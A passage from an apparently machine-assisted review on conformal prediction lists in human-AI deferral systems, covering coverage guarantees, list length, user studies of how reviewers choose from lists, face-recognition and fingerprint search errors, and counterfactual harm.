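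Suppose a clinic has nine calibration cases, on which the model gave the right answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76, 0.66, 0.55, 0.42, 0.25 and 0.08. The scores are then 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.24, 0.34, 0.45, 0.58, 0.75 and 0.92. For 80% list coverage, the position is 10 × 0.80 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.75, so the system lists every label with a probability of at least 0.25. The doubtful rash gets eczema and psoriasis, while the clear one gets only eczema. For 90% coverage, the system uses the ninth score, 0.92, so the minimum probability falls to 0.08 and ringworm is added to the list for the doubtful rash.

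With this score, conformal prediction produces the same kind of list as Ha's rule, but it sets the threshold, here 0.25, from the coverage target instead of from an estimate of the burden each candidate adds.

The method works because the new case's true score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places among the nine old ones, which is also why the formula uses *n* + 1. It therefore falls in the first eight places 80% of the time, or slightly more often if there are ties. For 95% coverage, the required position is 10 × 0.95, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the system must list every label. Taking the ninth score would guarantee only 90%. The clinic would need at least 19 calibration cases before the system could exclude any label at a 95% target.

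The argument assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than the usual assumption that cases are independent draws from the same source (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025, *Classification with Reject Option*). A new camera or a different mix of patients could violate exchangeability. The model's probabilities do not have to be accurate, though a poor model needs longer lists to reach the target.

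The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. If cases are independent and scores have no ties, the true list coverage of a system calibrated on nine cases varies around 80% with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points.

### An average over easy and hard cases

The guarantee is also an average over new cases, so lists in the review queue can fall short of it, as the first section explained. If the model's probabilities for the two rashes are correct, the one-item list for the clear rash contains the right answer 93% of the time, but the two-item list for the doubtful rash does so only 79% of the time.

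Chzhen and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet. They measured error rates and list lengths for whole classes, because the result for a single image is only whether its list contained the answer. With every method except fixed-length lists, the classes that got longer lists also had higher error rates. Harder images got more candidates, but not enough to fully make up for the added difficulty.

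An alternative is to add labels to each case's list until their probabilities total, say, 90%. This relies on accurate probabilities. In the ImageNet tests, many classes exceeded the permitted error rate even after recalibration. With a safety margin added, about 90% of classes stayed within the limit. When the permitted error was low, the lists could average far more than ten candidates.

No method can fully solve this problem without assumptions about the data. *Set-valued classification* cites a proof that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees list coverage for each individual case, whatever the data, must return trivial lists. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* cites a similar result for predicting quantities, such as a patient's length of hospital stay, where any such method gives infinitely wide ranges for almost everyone. Guarantees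 for broad groups of cases are easier to achieve.

### Accepting one-item lists

A conformal system can also use the length of a list to decide which cases to defer. It accepts the answer when the list has one item and sends the case to a person when it has more. The target *ε* then determines both the contents of the lists and the deferral rate. A higher coverage target makes lists longer, so fewer have only one item and more cases go to a person.

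With a perfect reviewer and a strict interface, the only terms left in the equation for the remaining risk are silent errors and missing answers. Here both come from lists that lack the right answer, so the conformal guarantee limits the total remaining risk to *ε* of all cases on average.

The guarantee does not limit the two kinds of error separately. Suppose the target is 80%, 60% of lists have one item and are right 90% of the time, and the other 40% contain the answer 65% of the time. The one-item lists then produce silent errors in 6% of all cases, and the longer lists miss the answer in 14%, for a total of 20%. The guarantee would also hold if silent errors made up 14% and missing answers 6%. That second system could be worse in practice, because a lenient interface could recover some missing answers but no silent errors. Selection errors would add to the 20% in both systems.

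Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work out the error rate of accepted answers when there are only two possible labels. A list with both labels always contains the right one, and an empty list never does. The remaining failures must all be among the one-item lists. If *e* is the share of empty lists and 1 − *d* is the share of accepted cases, the error rate among accepted cases is

*a* = (*ε* − *e*) / (1 − *d*)

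Suppose that *ε* is 5% and that, out of 1,000 cases, 500 get one-item lists and 10 get empty ones. About 50 lists should fail, including the 10 empty ones, so about 40 of the 500 accepted answers are wrong. That is 8%, compared with the system's stated error rate of 5%. An operator can make this estimate by counting lists, without knowing any of the right answers.

The formula is exact only for a randomised version of the method that is given the right answer after each case. With a fixed calibration set, the formula is approximate and needs a correction, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues say earlier papers left out. They also found that the estimate becomes noisy when *ε* is large, because few lists then have exactly one item.

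With more than two labels, failures can also come from longer lists that lack the answer, so the formula gives only an upper limit. In the 80% example, that limit is 0.20 / 0.60, or 33%, while the true error rate among accepted answers is 10%. A labelled test set would give a much better estimate.

Deferring by list length may also make some deferral rates impossible to reach. On one of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' datasets, no value of *ε* produced one-item lists for more than about 40% of cases, so at least about 60% had to go to review. An ordinary confidence threshold can usually defer any chosen share of cases.

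Second, a one-item list does not always mean that the model is confident. Suppose the cut-off is a probability of 0.25, the top answer has 0.40 and six others have 0.10 each. Only the top answer makes the list, so the system accepts it despite a 60% chance of error. Horiuchi's rule was meant to fix a similar problem, but here any error goes unnoticed. Requiring a minimum confidence score as well as a one-item list would send such cases to a person.

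If one-item lists save reviews, it makes sense to produce more of them. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds lists that balance this aim against average length while keeping the same list coverage. It often greatly reduced the share of lists without exactly one item, for example by 20%, while only slightly increasing average length. A deferral system could then need a fifth fewer reviews. But because overall coverage stays the same, some failures that were missing answers may become silent errors. An operator would need to measure *a* again before counting the saved reviews as a gain.

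### Separate thresholds for deferral and lists

A system can also use separate thresholds for deferral and list length. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) uses one threshold on the model's confidence to decide which cases to accept and a second to build lists for them. The operator chooses a minimum share of cases to accept and a maximum error rate for the lists.

Calibration is harder here because the accepted cases are not typical of all cases. Xu and colleagues calibrate the lists using only the calibration cases that pass the first threshold. They prove that these cases and a new accepted case remain exchangeable if the selection rule treats all of them alike. One version of the method recalculates the first threshold for each new case, using that case and the calibration cases together. A faster version sets the threshold once and adds a safety margin. Its guarantee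 holds with a chosen high probability, such as 95%, over the draw of calibration cases.

On CIFAR-10, the faster version was set to accept 70% of images and to leave out the right answer for at most 10% of those. It left out the right answer for about 9.6% of accepted images, and its lists averaged 2.45 labels. On retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, the lists averaged about 2.6 of the five possible grades. In both tests, the accepted cases had much shorter lists than the rejected ones would have had. But with an average of about 2.5 candidates, someone still has to choose an answer for many accepted cases, so the acceptance rate overstates the share of cases that the system can handle without a person.

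The guarantee also covers only the accepted cases, but a reviewer in a deferral system needs good lists for the others. The proof does not depend on the selected cases being the confident ones, however. If an operator fixes the confidence threshold in advance and calibrates only on held-out cases that fall below it, the guarantee applies to the deferred cases, and *ε* limits the average value of *m*.

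This leaves less data for setting the list cut-off and takes more of reviewers' time. With 1,000 calibration cases and a deferral rate of 30%, only about 300 cases remain, which raises the standard deviation of list coverage at a 90% target from about 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Reviewers need more time because the lists become longer wherever the ordinary method's coverage was below the target. In the 80% example, lists for deferred cases contained the answer only 65% of the time, so the system would have to add candidates until the lists contained it 80% of the time.

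## Do people choose the right candidate when it is on the list?

People often overlook the right answer even when it is on the list. In experiments on labelling images and short texts, participants missed it on roughly one in eight to one in two of the lists that contained it. These experiments are a way to estimate *s*, the selection error rate, but most of them showed people a list for every case, including those on which the model was confident. A deferring system would handle those cases alone, so its reviewers would face harder cases on average.

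### Fixed and variable lists compared

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared three levels of help: none, a fixed list of the model's three best answers, and a conformal list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. They preregistered the trial and randomly assigned 450 people to one level of help and one of three tasks, which gave 50 people per group. The tasks were:

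- naming an everyday object, photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, with 20 possible labels
- choosing which of ten emotion labels best fitted a Reddit comment
- deciding what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, with 20 categories such as athlete or political party

Each person practised on 20 examples and then labelled 100 photographs or 50 texts, with no time limit. The interface was lenient, meaning people could choose any label, listed or not. They knew how often the lists contained the right answer but did not see the model's ranking or confidence scores.

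To make both kinds of list contain the right answer equally often, the researchers measured how often the fixed lists missed it on calibration cases and set the conformal method to miss it at the same rate. On the test cases, the conformal lists contained the right answer slightly less often. The difference was largest on the emotion task, where they contained it 91.8% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the fixed lists. But the conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 candidates for photographs, 2.5 for emotions and 1.8 for names.

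People given conformal lists were the most accurate on all three tasks. The effect sizes below are differences in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between individuals.

| Task | Fixed list against no help | Conformal list against no help | Conformal against fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one between fixed lists and no help on photographs. On the emotion task, people got 59.1% right with conformal lists, 55.4% with fixed lists and, judging from the effect sizes, about 50% without help. The researchers used one-sided tests and a simpler method than they had preregistered. Of the three tasks, the difference between the two kinds of list was least certain on the emotion task, but it would also be significant in a two-sided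 test.

Lists did not reliably save time. People labelled names considerably faster with conformal lists than with fixed lists or no help, with an effect size of 0.9 in both comparisons. No other difference in response time was significant, and on the emotion task people without a list were fastest on average.

Conformal lists helped most when they had only one item, but a deferral system that accepts one-item lists automatically would never show them to a reviewer. Cresswell and colleagues also repeated the photograph task with a weaker model, whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. The stronger model improved people's accuracy much more with conformal lists than with fixed ones, largely because it produced more one-item lists. The trial is therefore good evidence for conformal lists as a general aid, but it probably overstates their advantage in a review queue.

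### People against the model alone

On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, 8 points more than the people it was helping. The model was also more accurate than they were on names, where it was right 91.1% of the time. On photographs, every group of people was more accurate than the model, including the group with no help.

On the emotion task, participants could have matched the model by always choosing its top answer, but a list of several candidates did not show which one that was. Leaving out the ranking may have lowered their accuracy. A ranking would help less in a review queue, where the top answer is wrong more often. These averages also combine easy and hard cases. Deferral can work even if the model is better overall, as long as people are better on the cases it defers.

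The model's weaknesses also affected the people using its lists. People with conformal lists tended to do worse than unaided people on several kinds of object that the model was poor at recognising, including batteries, buckets and mobile phones. On others, such as candles and sandals, they did better than either the model or unaided people.

People chose a listed label about as often as the lists contained the right answer. With conformal lists, they chose a listed label 95% of the time on photographs, 92% on emotions and 99% on names, close to the advertised coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With fixed lists, the rates were 97%, 94% and 99%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length of conformal lists helps people judge when to trust a list. But the rates for the two kinds of list differ by at most two points, and people could choose unlisted labels at the right overall rate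 but in the wrong cases.

### Are shorter lists easier to use?

In a follow-up on the emotion task, 50 new participants saw conformal lists with the same coverage target but an average of 2.77 candidates instead of 2.49. They got 56.9% right, compared with 59.1% for the original group. With standard errors of about 1.3 and 1.2 points, the gap could easily be due to chance. Accuracy at any given list length was similar in the two groups, but the new group saw fewer one-item lists, on which people did best.

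Comparing long and short lists across different cases can be misleading, because conformal methods give harder cases longer lists. In the original trial, even people who saw no lists did worse on the cases with longer lists. A better test is to show people different lists for the same case.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did this in their study of strict and lenient interfaces. They used 1,200 images from 16 everyday categories, such as bears, bicycles and ovens, with visual noise added to make them harder to recognize. People alone got 76.0% right, and the model alone got 84.8%. For each image, they worked out every list that any conformal setting could produce from their model and calibration data. Their 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers, covering 19,200 combinations of image and list.

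When the right answer was listed, people using the strict interface chose it more often from shorter lists, except on easy images, which almost everyone labelled correctly anyway. Because the researchers grouped images by difficulty before comparing, this result is the strongest evidence here that list length itself affects *s*.

Babbar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much smaller study of their scheme, which defers some cases to an expert without a list. They trained a model to recognise cases that an expert was likely to get right, deferred those cases, and calibrated the lists on the rest. The remaining cases were easier for the model, so shorter lists could reach the same coverage. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, deferring a fifth of the images cut the average list from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

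They then gave 15 of these images to 60 people. Half saw ordinary conformal lists for all 15. The other half used the new scheme, with shorter lists for 12 images and no list for the other three. Accuracy was 67% with ordinary lists and 76% with the new scheme. On the 12 images for which both groups had a list containing the right answer, accuracy was 81% with ordinary lists and 88% with shorter ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with ordinary lists chose a wrong label from the list for 19% of these images, compared with 6% for people with shorter lists.

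Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar and colleagues hand-picked the images. For every image in the 12-image comparison, the new scheme gave a shorter list than the ordinary one, and both lists contained the answer. The ordinary lists for the other three images lacked the answer, and these three account for roughly a third of the overall gap. Images picked this way are not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

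Given this objection, the 9-point gain can't be used to estimate what the scheme would achieve on ordinary images. The objection matters less for the narrower finding about list length, because both groups labelled the same 12 images. In the earlier comparison of lists with single suggestions, the choice of images should have favoured lists, because for a third of the images the model's top answer was wrong but the list contained the right one. People given lists still did no better than people given single suggestions.

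### Hard and distorted images

With 10 or 20 possible labels, people can read through all of them without help. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a task with 1,000 labels. The study divided 600 participants equally between four displays: no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal list with a 95% coverage target. Only the displays with one or ten answers included confidence scores. Participants could also search all the labels and choose one the model had not suggested.

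Each person labelled 16 images. Four were ordinary photographs, and 12 had severe blur, snow or frost effects that the model had not been calibrated on. The researchers balanced easy and hard images, and shorter and longer lists. They classed an image as hard if the model had given its correct label a low probability. The correct label isn't available when a working system selects cases to defer, so the hard images only loosely resemble those in a review queue.

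| Display | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Person with no predictions | 53% | 38% |
| Model alone | 73% | 52% |
| Person with top answer | 74% | 59% |
| Person with top ten | 76% | 59% |
| Person with conformal list | 73% | 63% |

On ordinary images, people did no better with conformal lists than with simpler displays. On the hard ones, they got 74.2% right when the lists averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 52, although nine in ten lists contained the correct label in both groups.

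Conformal lists were most useful on some of the hard distorted images. In one group of these images, the lists averaged 30 labels and the model's top answer was always wrong. People with conformal lists got 45.1% right, compared with 36.3% for people who saw the top ten answers. People who saw only the top answer got 16.9% right, which was worse than the 23.6% for people with no predictions.

On hard distorted images, where lists averaged 91 labels, people got 51.1% right with a list and 52.2% without one. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions in such cases, which a deferral system could do by withholding any list above a set length.

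The comparison between shorter and longer lists is less reliable than the one between displays. Each group had only ten images, and the statistical model accounted for differences between people but not between individual images. Unaided people got 52.2% right on the hard distorted images with the longest lists and 23.6% on those with shorter lists, so the two groups differed in more than list length. The distorted images also favoured conformal lists. The list contained the answer for about nine in ten of the hard ones, whereas for three of the five types of distortion the rate across all images was between 72% and 76%.

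Participants overestimated how much the lists helped. Those with conformal lists said they would pay $1.78 on average to have them for another 16 images, but the lists had increased their earnings by about $1. People with the other displays overestimated the benefit by similar amounts. Like the higher trust ratings in Babbar and colleagues' first test, this suggests that reviewers' satisfaction is a poor guide to *s*.

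### Estimating the selection error rate

List coverage and people's accuracy together give a minimum selection error rate. If 90% of lists contain the answer and people get 74.2% of cases right, they missed the answer on at least 15.8 of every 90 lists that contained it, or about 18%. The true rate is higher if some of their right answers came from outside the list. The emotion figures below come from Cresswell and colleagues, and the image figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

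| Task and average list length | Lists containing the answer | People correct | Minimum selection error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, 3 (fixed) | 94% | 55.4% | 41% |
| Emotions, 2.5 | 92% | 59.1% | 36% |
| Hard ordinary images, 8 | 90% | 74.2% | 18% |
| Hard ordinary images, 52 | 90% | 52.8% | 41% |
| Easy distorted images, 10 (fixed) | 100% | 85.7% | 14% |
| Easy distorted images, 17 | 100% | 79.5% | 21% |
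| Hard distorted images, 30 | 90% | 45.1% | 50% |
| Hard distorted images, 91 | 90% | 51.1% | 43% |

The worked example in the first section used a rate of 15%, which looks optimistic for most of these tasks. But the tasks did not require professional expertise, and trained reviewers may do better in their own field.

Some errors on the emotion task may also be reasonable disagreements. In one example, a Reddit user tells someone that their post is relatable and hopes they are OK. The list offered admiration, approval and optimism, and only optimism counted as correct.

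On the hard distorted images with the longest lists, people were almost equally accurate with and without the list, so a selection error does not mean that the list caused the mistake.

### Choosing lists for human accuracy

Longer lists omit the right answer less often but lead to more selection errors, so the best list coverage for a reviewer under a strict interface may be lower than a designer would otherwise choose. Suppose that with 95% coverage, people choose wrongly in 15% of the cases where the right answer is listed, and that with shorter lists and 90% coverage, they do so in 8%. They would get about 81% of all cases right with the longer lists and 83% with the shorter ones.

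Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez look for the best setting by testing people directly. With their 120 calibration images, a conformal method can produce only 120 settings. The simplest approach would be to test each setting on many people and keep the most accurate. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez need fewer responses because they assume that a person who can find the right answer on a long list would also find it on any shorter list that still includes it.

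Suppose the patient with the rash in the first section has psoriasis. If a reviewer sees eczema, psoriasis and ringworm and correctly picks psoriasis, the method infers that the reviewer would also have been right with only eczema and psoriasis. With eczema alone, a strict interface would have forced an error. One response therefore gives a result for every shorter list. If the reviewer wrongly picks eczema, the method infers that the reviewer would also have been wrong with any longer list.

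The method starts with the middle setting and repeatedly halves what remains, so it can get a result for all 120 settings from about seven responses. It repeats this with new cases and drops settings once they are clearly worse than another. In tests on the recorded responses, it lost less accuracy during the search than standard methods did. The settings it found also gave higher human accuracy than those from an earlier method, which relied on a mathematical model of how experts choose.

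Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the same person can't judge the same case for the first time with two different lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore shuffled people's successes and failures between lists so that the assumption would hold less well. Even when they shuffled the results for every image, the setting chosen by one version of the method was only 3.8% less accurate than the best setting.

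The search also needs the correct answer after each response, which may be available during a pilot but not in daily use. For a deferral system, the pilot should use only deferred cases, since the setting that works best across all cases may not work best for these.

The strict interface's advantage over the lenient one, mentioned in the first section, held at all the settings that performed well. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain that, under the lenient interface, people missed a listed answer more often than they supplied a missing one. This does not fully explain the advantage, because people also miss listed answers under the strict interface. The explanation also depends on how many more they miss when they can choose answers outside the list. The higher accuracy still favours the strict interface for this task, but the result may not hold when people know much more than the model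 or have 1,000 labels to choose from.

### Is there a best way to use a list?

Hullman and colleagues argue that theory does not identify a best way to choose from a plain list, and describe several strategies a person might follow.

Suppose a doctor first gives a rash a 50% chance of being eczema, 30% psoriasis and 20% ringworm. A list with 95% coverage then shows only psoriasis and ringworm. The doctor might split the 95% between them in proportion to the original estimates, giving psoriasis 57%, ringworm 38% and eczema the remaining 5%. This is understandable but incorrect, because the 95% does not apply to each individual list. A doctor who remembered how often each condition had been correct when this list appeared could do better. Someone with no idea which is right might pick one of the two at random.

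*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme reviewers: one who always recognises the right answer if it is listed, and one who picks from the list at random. With the fixed lists of three on the emotion task, the perfect reviewer would be right 94% of the time and the random one 31%. Real people were right 55% of the time, which is closer to random than to perfect choice. With the top ten answers for easy distorted images, the perfect reviewer would be right 100% of the time and the random one 10%, and people were right 86% of the time. Assuming either extreme when designing a system would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of people's accuracy on at least one of these tasks.

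People also differ in how they use the same display. Among those who saw conformal lists in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 39% described starting with the list and checking it against their own judgement. Another 23% formed a view first and then consulted the list, while 10% used it only when an image was too hard. This supports Hullman and colleagues' claim that the list alone does not determine how people choose. Even so, people in two of the trials did better with lists than without help. Hullman and colleagues accept that an ill-defined tool can still be useful, but they warn that a setting tuned on one group may work poorly after small changes to the task or the users.

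One way to handle variation between people is to choose reviewers for each case. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses conformal lists to select which experts' answers to combine for each image. The method did better than simpler ways of choosing experts, but Paat and Shen tested it in a simulation with recorded answers, so the results don't show how those experts would have responded to a list.

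Theory does give a best strategy in one situation, when someone has only the list and wants to limit the worst outcome. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this person should choose the action whose worst result across the listed answers is least bad. If a list contains psoriasis and melanoma, for example, a doctor would test for melanoma even if psoriasis seemed more likely. But this rule is for choosing an action, and it may conflict with picking the label most likely to be correct, which all of these experiments rewarded.

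The alternative is to show calibrated probabilities. These are all a reviewer needs to make the best choice if they have no information beyond what the model uses, but then the system could usually make the choice itself. A reviewer adds more when they have extra information, such as a patient's history. The model's probabilities are then no longer the right ones for the decision, and relying on them too heavily could make it worse. Calibrating probabilities across many labels can also take an impractical amount of data, while conformal coverage is easier to achieve.

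The experiments do not settle whether people choose better with or without scores. On easy distorted images, people were right 85.7% of the time when shown the top ten answers with scores, and 79.5% of the time when shown conformal lists without scores. Both displays always contained the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores may have helped. But half of those conformal lists averaged 28 labels, so their length could also explain the gap. On hard distorted images, people did better with conformal lists, but those lists also contained the right answer far more often. A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same lists for the same deferred cases and show calibrated probabilities to only one group.

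## Do reviewers notice when the right answer is missing?

A reviewer can recover a missing answer only after realising that none of the listed candidates is right. The experiments in the previous section provide little evidence on this, because most of their lists contained the answer. Face search gives a more direct test. Software compares a photograph with a large database and returns the most similar faces, and a person decides which of them, if any, shows the same individual. The individual may not be in the database, so "not here" is often the right answer, whereas a rash always has a correct diagnosis.

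### Eight passport photographs

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied a search that Australian passport officers use to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight closest faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the order. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

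In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists without feedback. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. Answering "not here" every time would have scored 50%. In an earlier test by other researchers, which used lists of ten faces and photographs taken only minutes apart, people made errors on 30% of lists. In the student experiment, the two photographs of an adult were almost ten years apart on average, and the software had chosen the other faces for their resemblance to the applicant.

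The overall score combines different mistakes. If the applicant is on the list, a participant can miss the match by saying "not here" or can pick the wrong face. If the applicant is absent, any pick is wrong, and "not here" is a correct rejection. Participants made more misses and more wrong picks with children's faces than with adults' faces, but about as many correct rejections. Wrong picks seem to have been the main problem. One of the researchers wrote in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) that people made errors on half the lists and chose the wrong person 40% of the time. If both figures refer to all lists, about 80% of the errors were wrong picks.

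The second experiment tested 48 untrained people, 24 passport officers who routinely check such lists, and seven specialist facial examiners, giving everyone 18 seconds per list. The untrained group got 47.6% right and the passport officers 48.1%, although the officers averaged eight years in the job. The specialists got 69.1% right. They were about 25 percentage points better than the other groups at rejecting lists without the applicant, and about 18 points better at finding the applicant in the other lists. They wrongly said "not here" as often as everyone else, so their whole advantage came from picking fewer wrong faces.

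The size of that advantage is uncertain because the study tested seven specialists, and its design cannot separate the effects of training and talent. Years of service did not predict accuracy in either group of officers. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them on realistic lists.

Matches were far more common in the experiment than in passport offices, where perhaps one application in 400 is fraudulent. An officer who checks 60 lists a day would see a real match about once every seven working days. If officers still picked a wrong face on 40% of lists, they would raise about 160 false alarms for each fraud. They would probably become more cautious, but people tend to overlook rare cases, so they might miss more real matches. The experiment shows that people find lists of lookalikes very hard to check, but it does not measure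 the error rate of a working passport office.

In the worked example from the first section, 20% of the deferral system's lists lacked the answer, compared with half of the lists in White and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers who learn that the answer is usually there may be even less willing to reject a list.

### Longer lists and newer software

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) modelled their test on the Italian police system, which returns 50 faces for every search. They asked 180 untrained people to study a face for five seconds and then look for it among 50 candidates. Participants could view any candidate side by side with the target.

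Averaged over the nine equal groups in the study, people found the target on 58% of the lists that contained it, picked someone else on 20% and said the target was absent on 22%. When the target was missing, they correctly rejected 64% of the lists but picked a stranger from the other 36%. That is still better than the students did with passport photographs.

When the target was absent, people picked a wrong face from 28% of lists if they saw the candidates in a grid, 41% if they saw four at a time and 40% if they saw one at a time. The difference between the grid and one at a time was not statistically significant. Showing the software's similarity percentages had no clear effect on accuracy.

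In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people recruited online a photograph of a robber alongside three candidates, and let them answer "none of them." Participants did this for two robberies, and the robber was never among the candidates. In one task 74% of people picked an innocent candidate, and in the other 57% did.

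In the first task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score. People rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the robber but did not choose it more often than the others. In the second task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, and people chose that candidate 51% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The participants had no training, and most did badly on an attention check, so professionals may well reject more lists. But giving people the option to answer "none of them" was not enough to make them use it.

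Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, as police often do in eyewitness line-ups, but Naser and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for software-generated lists. Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding faces of people known to be innocent, so that picking one reveals an error. This seems more useful for deferral. A deferral service could do something similar by occasionally giving reviewers a solved case with the right answer removed from the list and counting how many notice.

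More accurate software will produce fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to spot. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human decisions in unfamiliar face matching* argues that false matches from current commercial systems are rare and usually involve people who look alike. A reviewer can easily see that a mask or an injury caused an error, but has no such clue when two strangers look alike. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) showed people single pairs of faces along with a simulated system's decision. People often failed to correct the system's mistakes and did worse than the system would have done alone.

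### Does an item's rank change the decision?

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, US authorities arrested Brandon Mayfield because a fingerprint from the investigation appeared to match his. According to PsyBlog's *Fingerprints, Experts and Emotions*, they released him two weeks later, when Spanish police found the print's real owner. A database search had brought up Mayfield's print. Dror and Wertheim (2011) point out in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions* that a system able to search tens of millions of prints is also very good at finding innocent people whose prints look almost the same.

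Researchers tested whether a print's place on a list of candidates affects the examiner. During their normal work, 23 fingerprint examiners received lists of 10 or 20 candidates for 160 marks, without knowing they were in a study. For each mark, the researchers put the matching print at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom of some lists and left it out of others. Examiners had to judge every print on the list.

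When examiners compared a mark with its true match, they failed to identify it 27% of the time, either ruling it out or calling it inconclusive. The rate was 26% when the match was at the top of the list, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the bottom. These differences could easily be due to chance. But examiners spent longer on a matching print when it was at the top, and when they decided quickly, they were more likely to overlook a match lower down than one at the top. In a second experiment, changing the software's scores had no detectable effect.

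Examiners rarely identified the wrong print. They made 49 false identifications in about 53,400 comparisons with non-matching prints, and 12 after the researchers removed likely clerical errors. But the database held prints from only about 3,000 people, so it probably contained few close lookalikes.

The false identifications clustered near the top of the lists, and some occurred when the real match was further down. Dror and Wertheim see this as evidence that rank biases examiners. Another possible explanation is that the prints near the top looked more like the mark, since the researchers moved only the matching print and seem to have left the others in the software's order. Shuffling all the candidates would separate the two explanations.

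Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe a fingerprint service that is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the list, though they want more research first. Shuffling has a drawback for deferred cases, because rank also helps reviewers when the model's first choice is right, which it was 45% of the time in the worked example.

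### When the list spoils a correct judgement

A missing answer does the most damage when the reviewer would have found it alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm: the person would have been right without the list and is wrong with it. For a single case, they define it as

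harm = max(0, *A* − *B*)

where *A* is 1 if the person is right alone and *B* is 1 if the same person would be right with the list. Both are otherwise zero. A case that the list rescues counts as zero rather than as negative harm, so a list can raise average accuracy and still cause a good deal of harm.

In the first section's example, the reviewer got 30% of deferred cases wrong alone and 32% wrong with a strict list that lacked the right answer 20% of the time. Suppose the reviewer alone would have been right on half of the cases where the list lacked the answer. Then, in every 100 deferred cases, 10 patients get a wrong label that they would not have had without the list. The error rate rises by only two points because the list also prevents 8 other errors by narrowing the choice.

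Nobody can observe both *A* and *B* for one case, so Straitouri and colleagues reuse the assumption behind the earlier search for the best list length. They assume that a person who finds the right answer among all the labels would also find it on a shorter list that includes it. Under this assumption, a list can do harm only by omitting the right answer. The harm rate is then the share of cases in which the person is right without a list and the list omits the answer. A designer can measure this rate without showing anyone a list.

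The method works as follows:

1. Collect *n* cases with known answers and ask people to judge them unaided.
2. For each possible list setting, count the cases in which the person was right but the list would have left out the answer. Call this number *k*.
3. Choose a harm limit *α*, and keep every setting for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than *α*.

With a limit of 1%, a setting can have up to nine harmful omissions in a sample of 1,000 cases, but none in a sample of 120. A designer with a small sample may therefore have to use longer lists than necessary. The guarantee holds on average, provided that new cases and reviewers resemble those in the sample.

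A weaker version of the assumption, which experiments can check, is that people as a group do at least as well with a shorter list that still contains the answer. Some people could then be misled by a list that includes the answer while others benefit, so the method gives only a range. The lower limit is still 10% in the example. The upper limit is 30%, because it adds the 20% of cases in which the answer was listed but the person was wrong when working alone. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the limits is often large.

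On the noisy everyday images from the earlier strict-interface study, every setting of the method that removed labels caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit. A designer who wants to keep harm that low must therefore accept lower average accuracy. The method also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, which would be a serious flaw if an omitted condition were melanoma.

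Letting people keep their own answer reduces this harm but does not prevent it. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, 2026) asked 50 people to count shapes in a cluttered image shown for one second. Each person guessed a range of three numbers, saw a list from an AI model, looked at the image again for half a second and could then revise the range. With one version of the system, people whose first range included the right number dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's list included it and in 35.3% when the list left it out.

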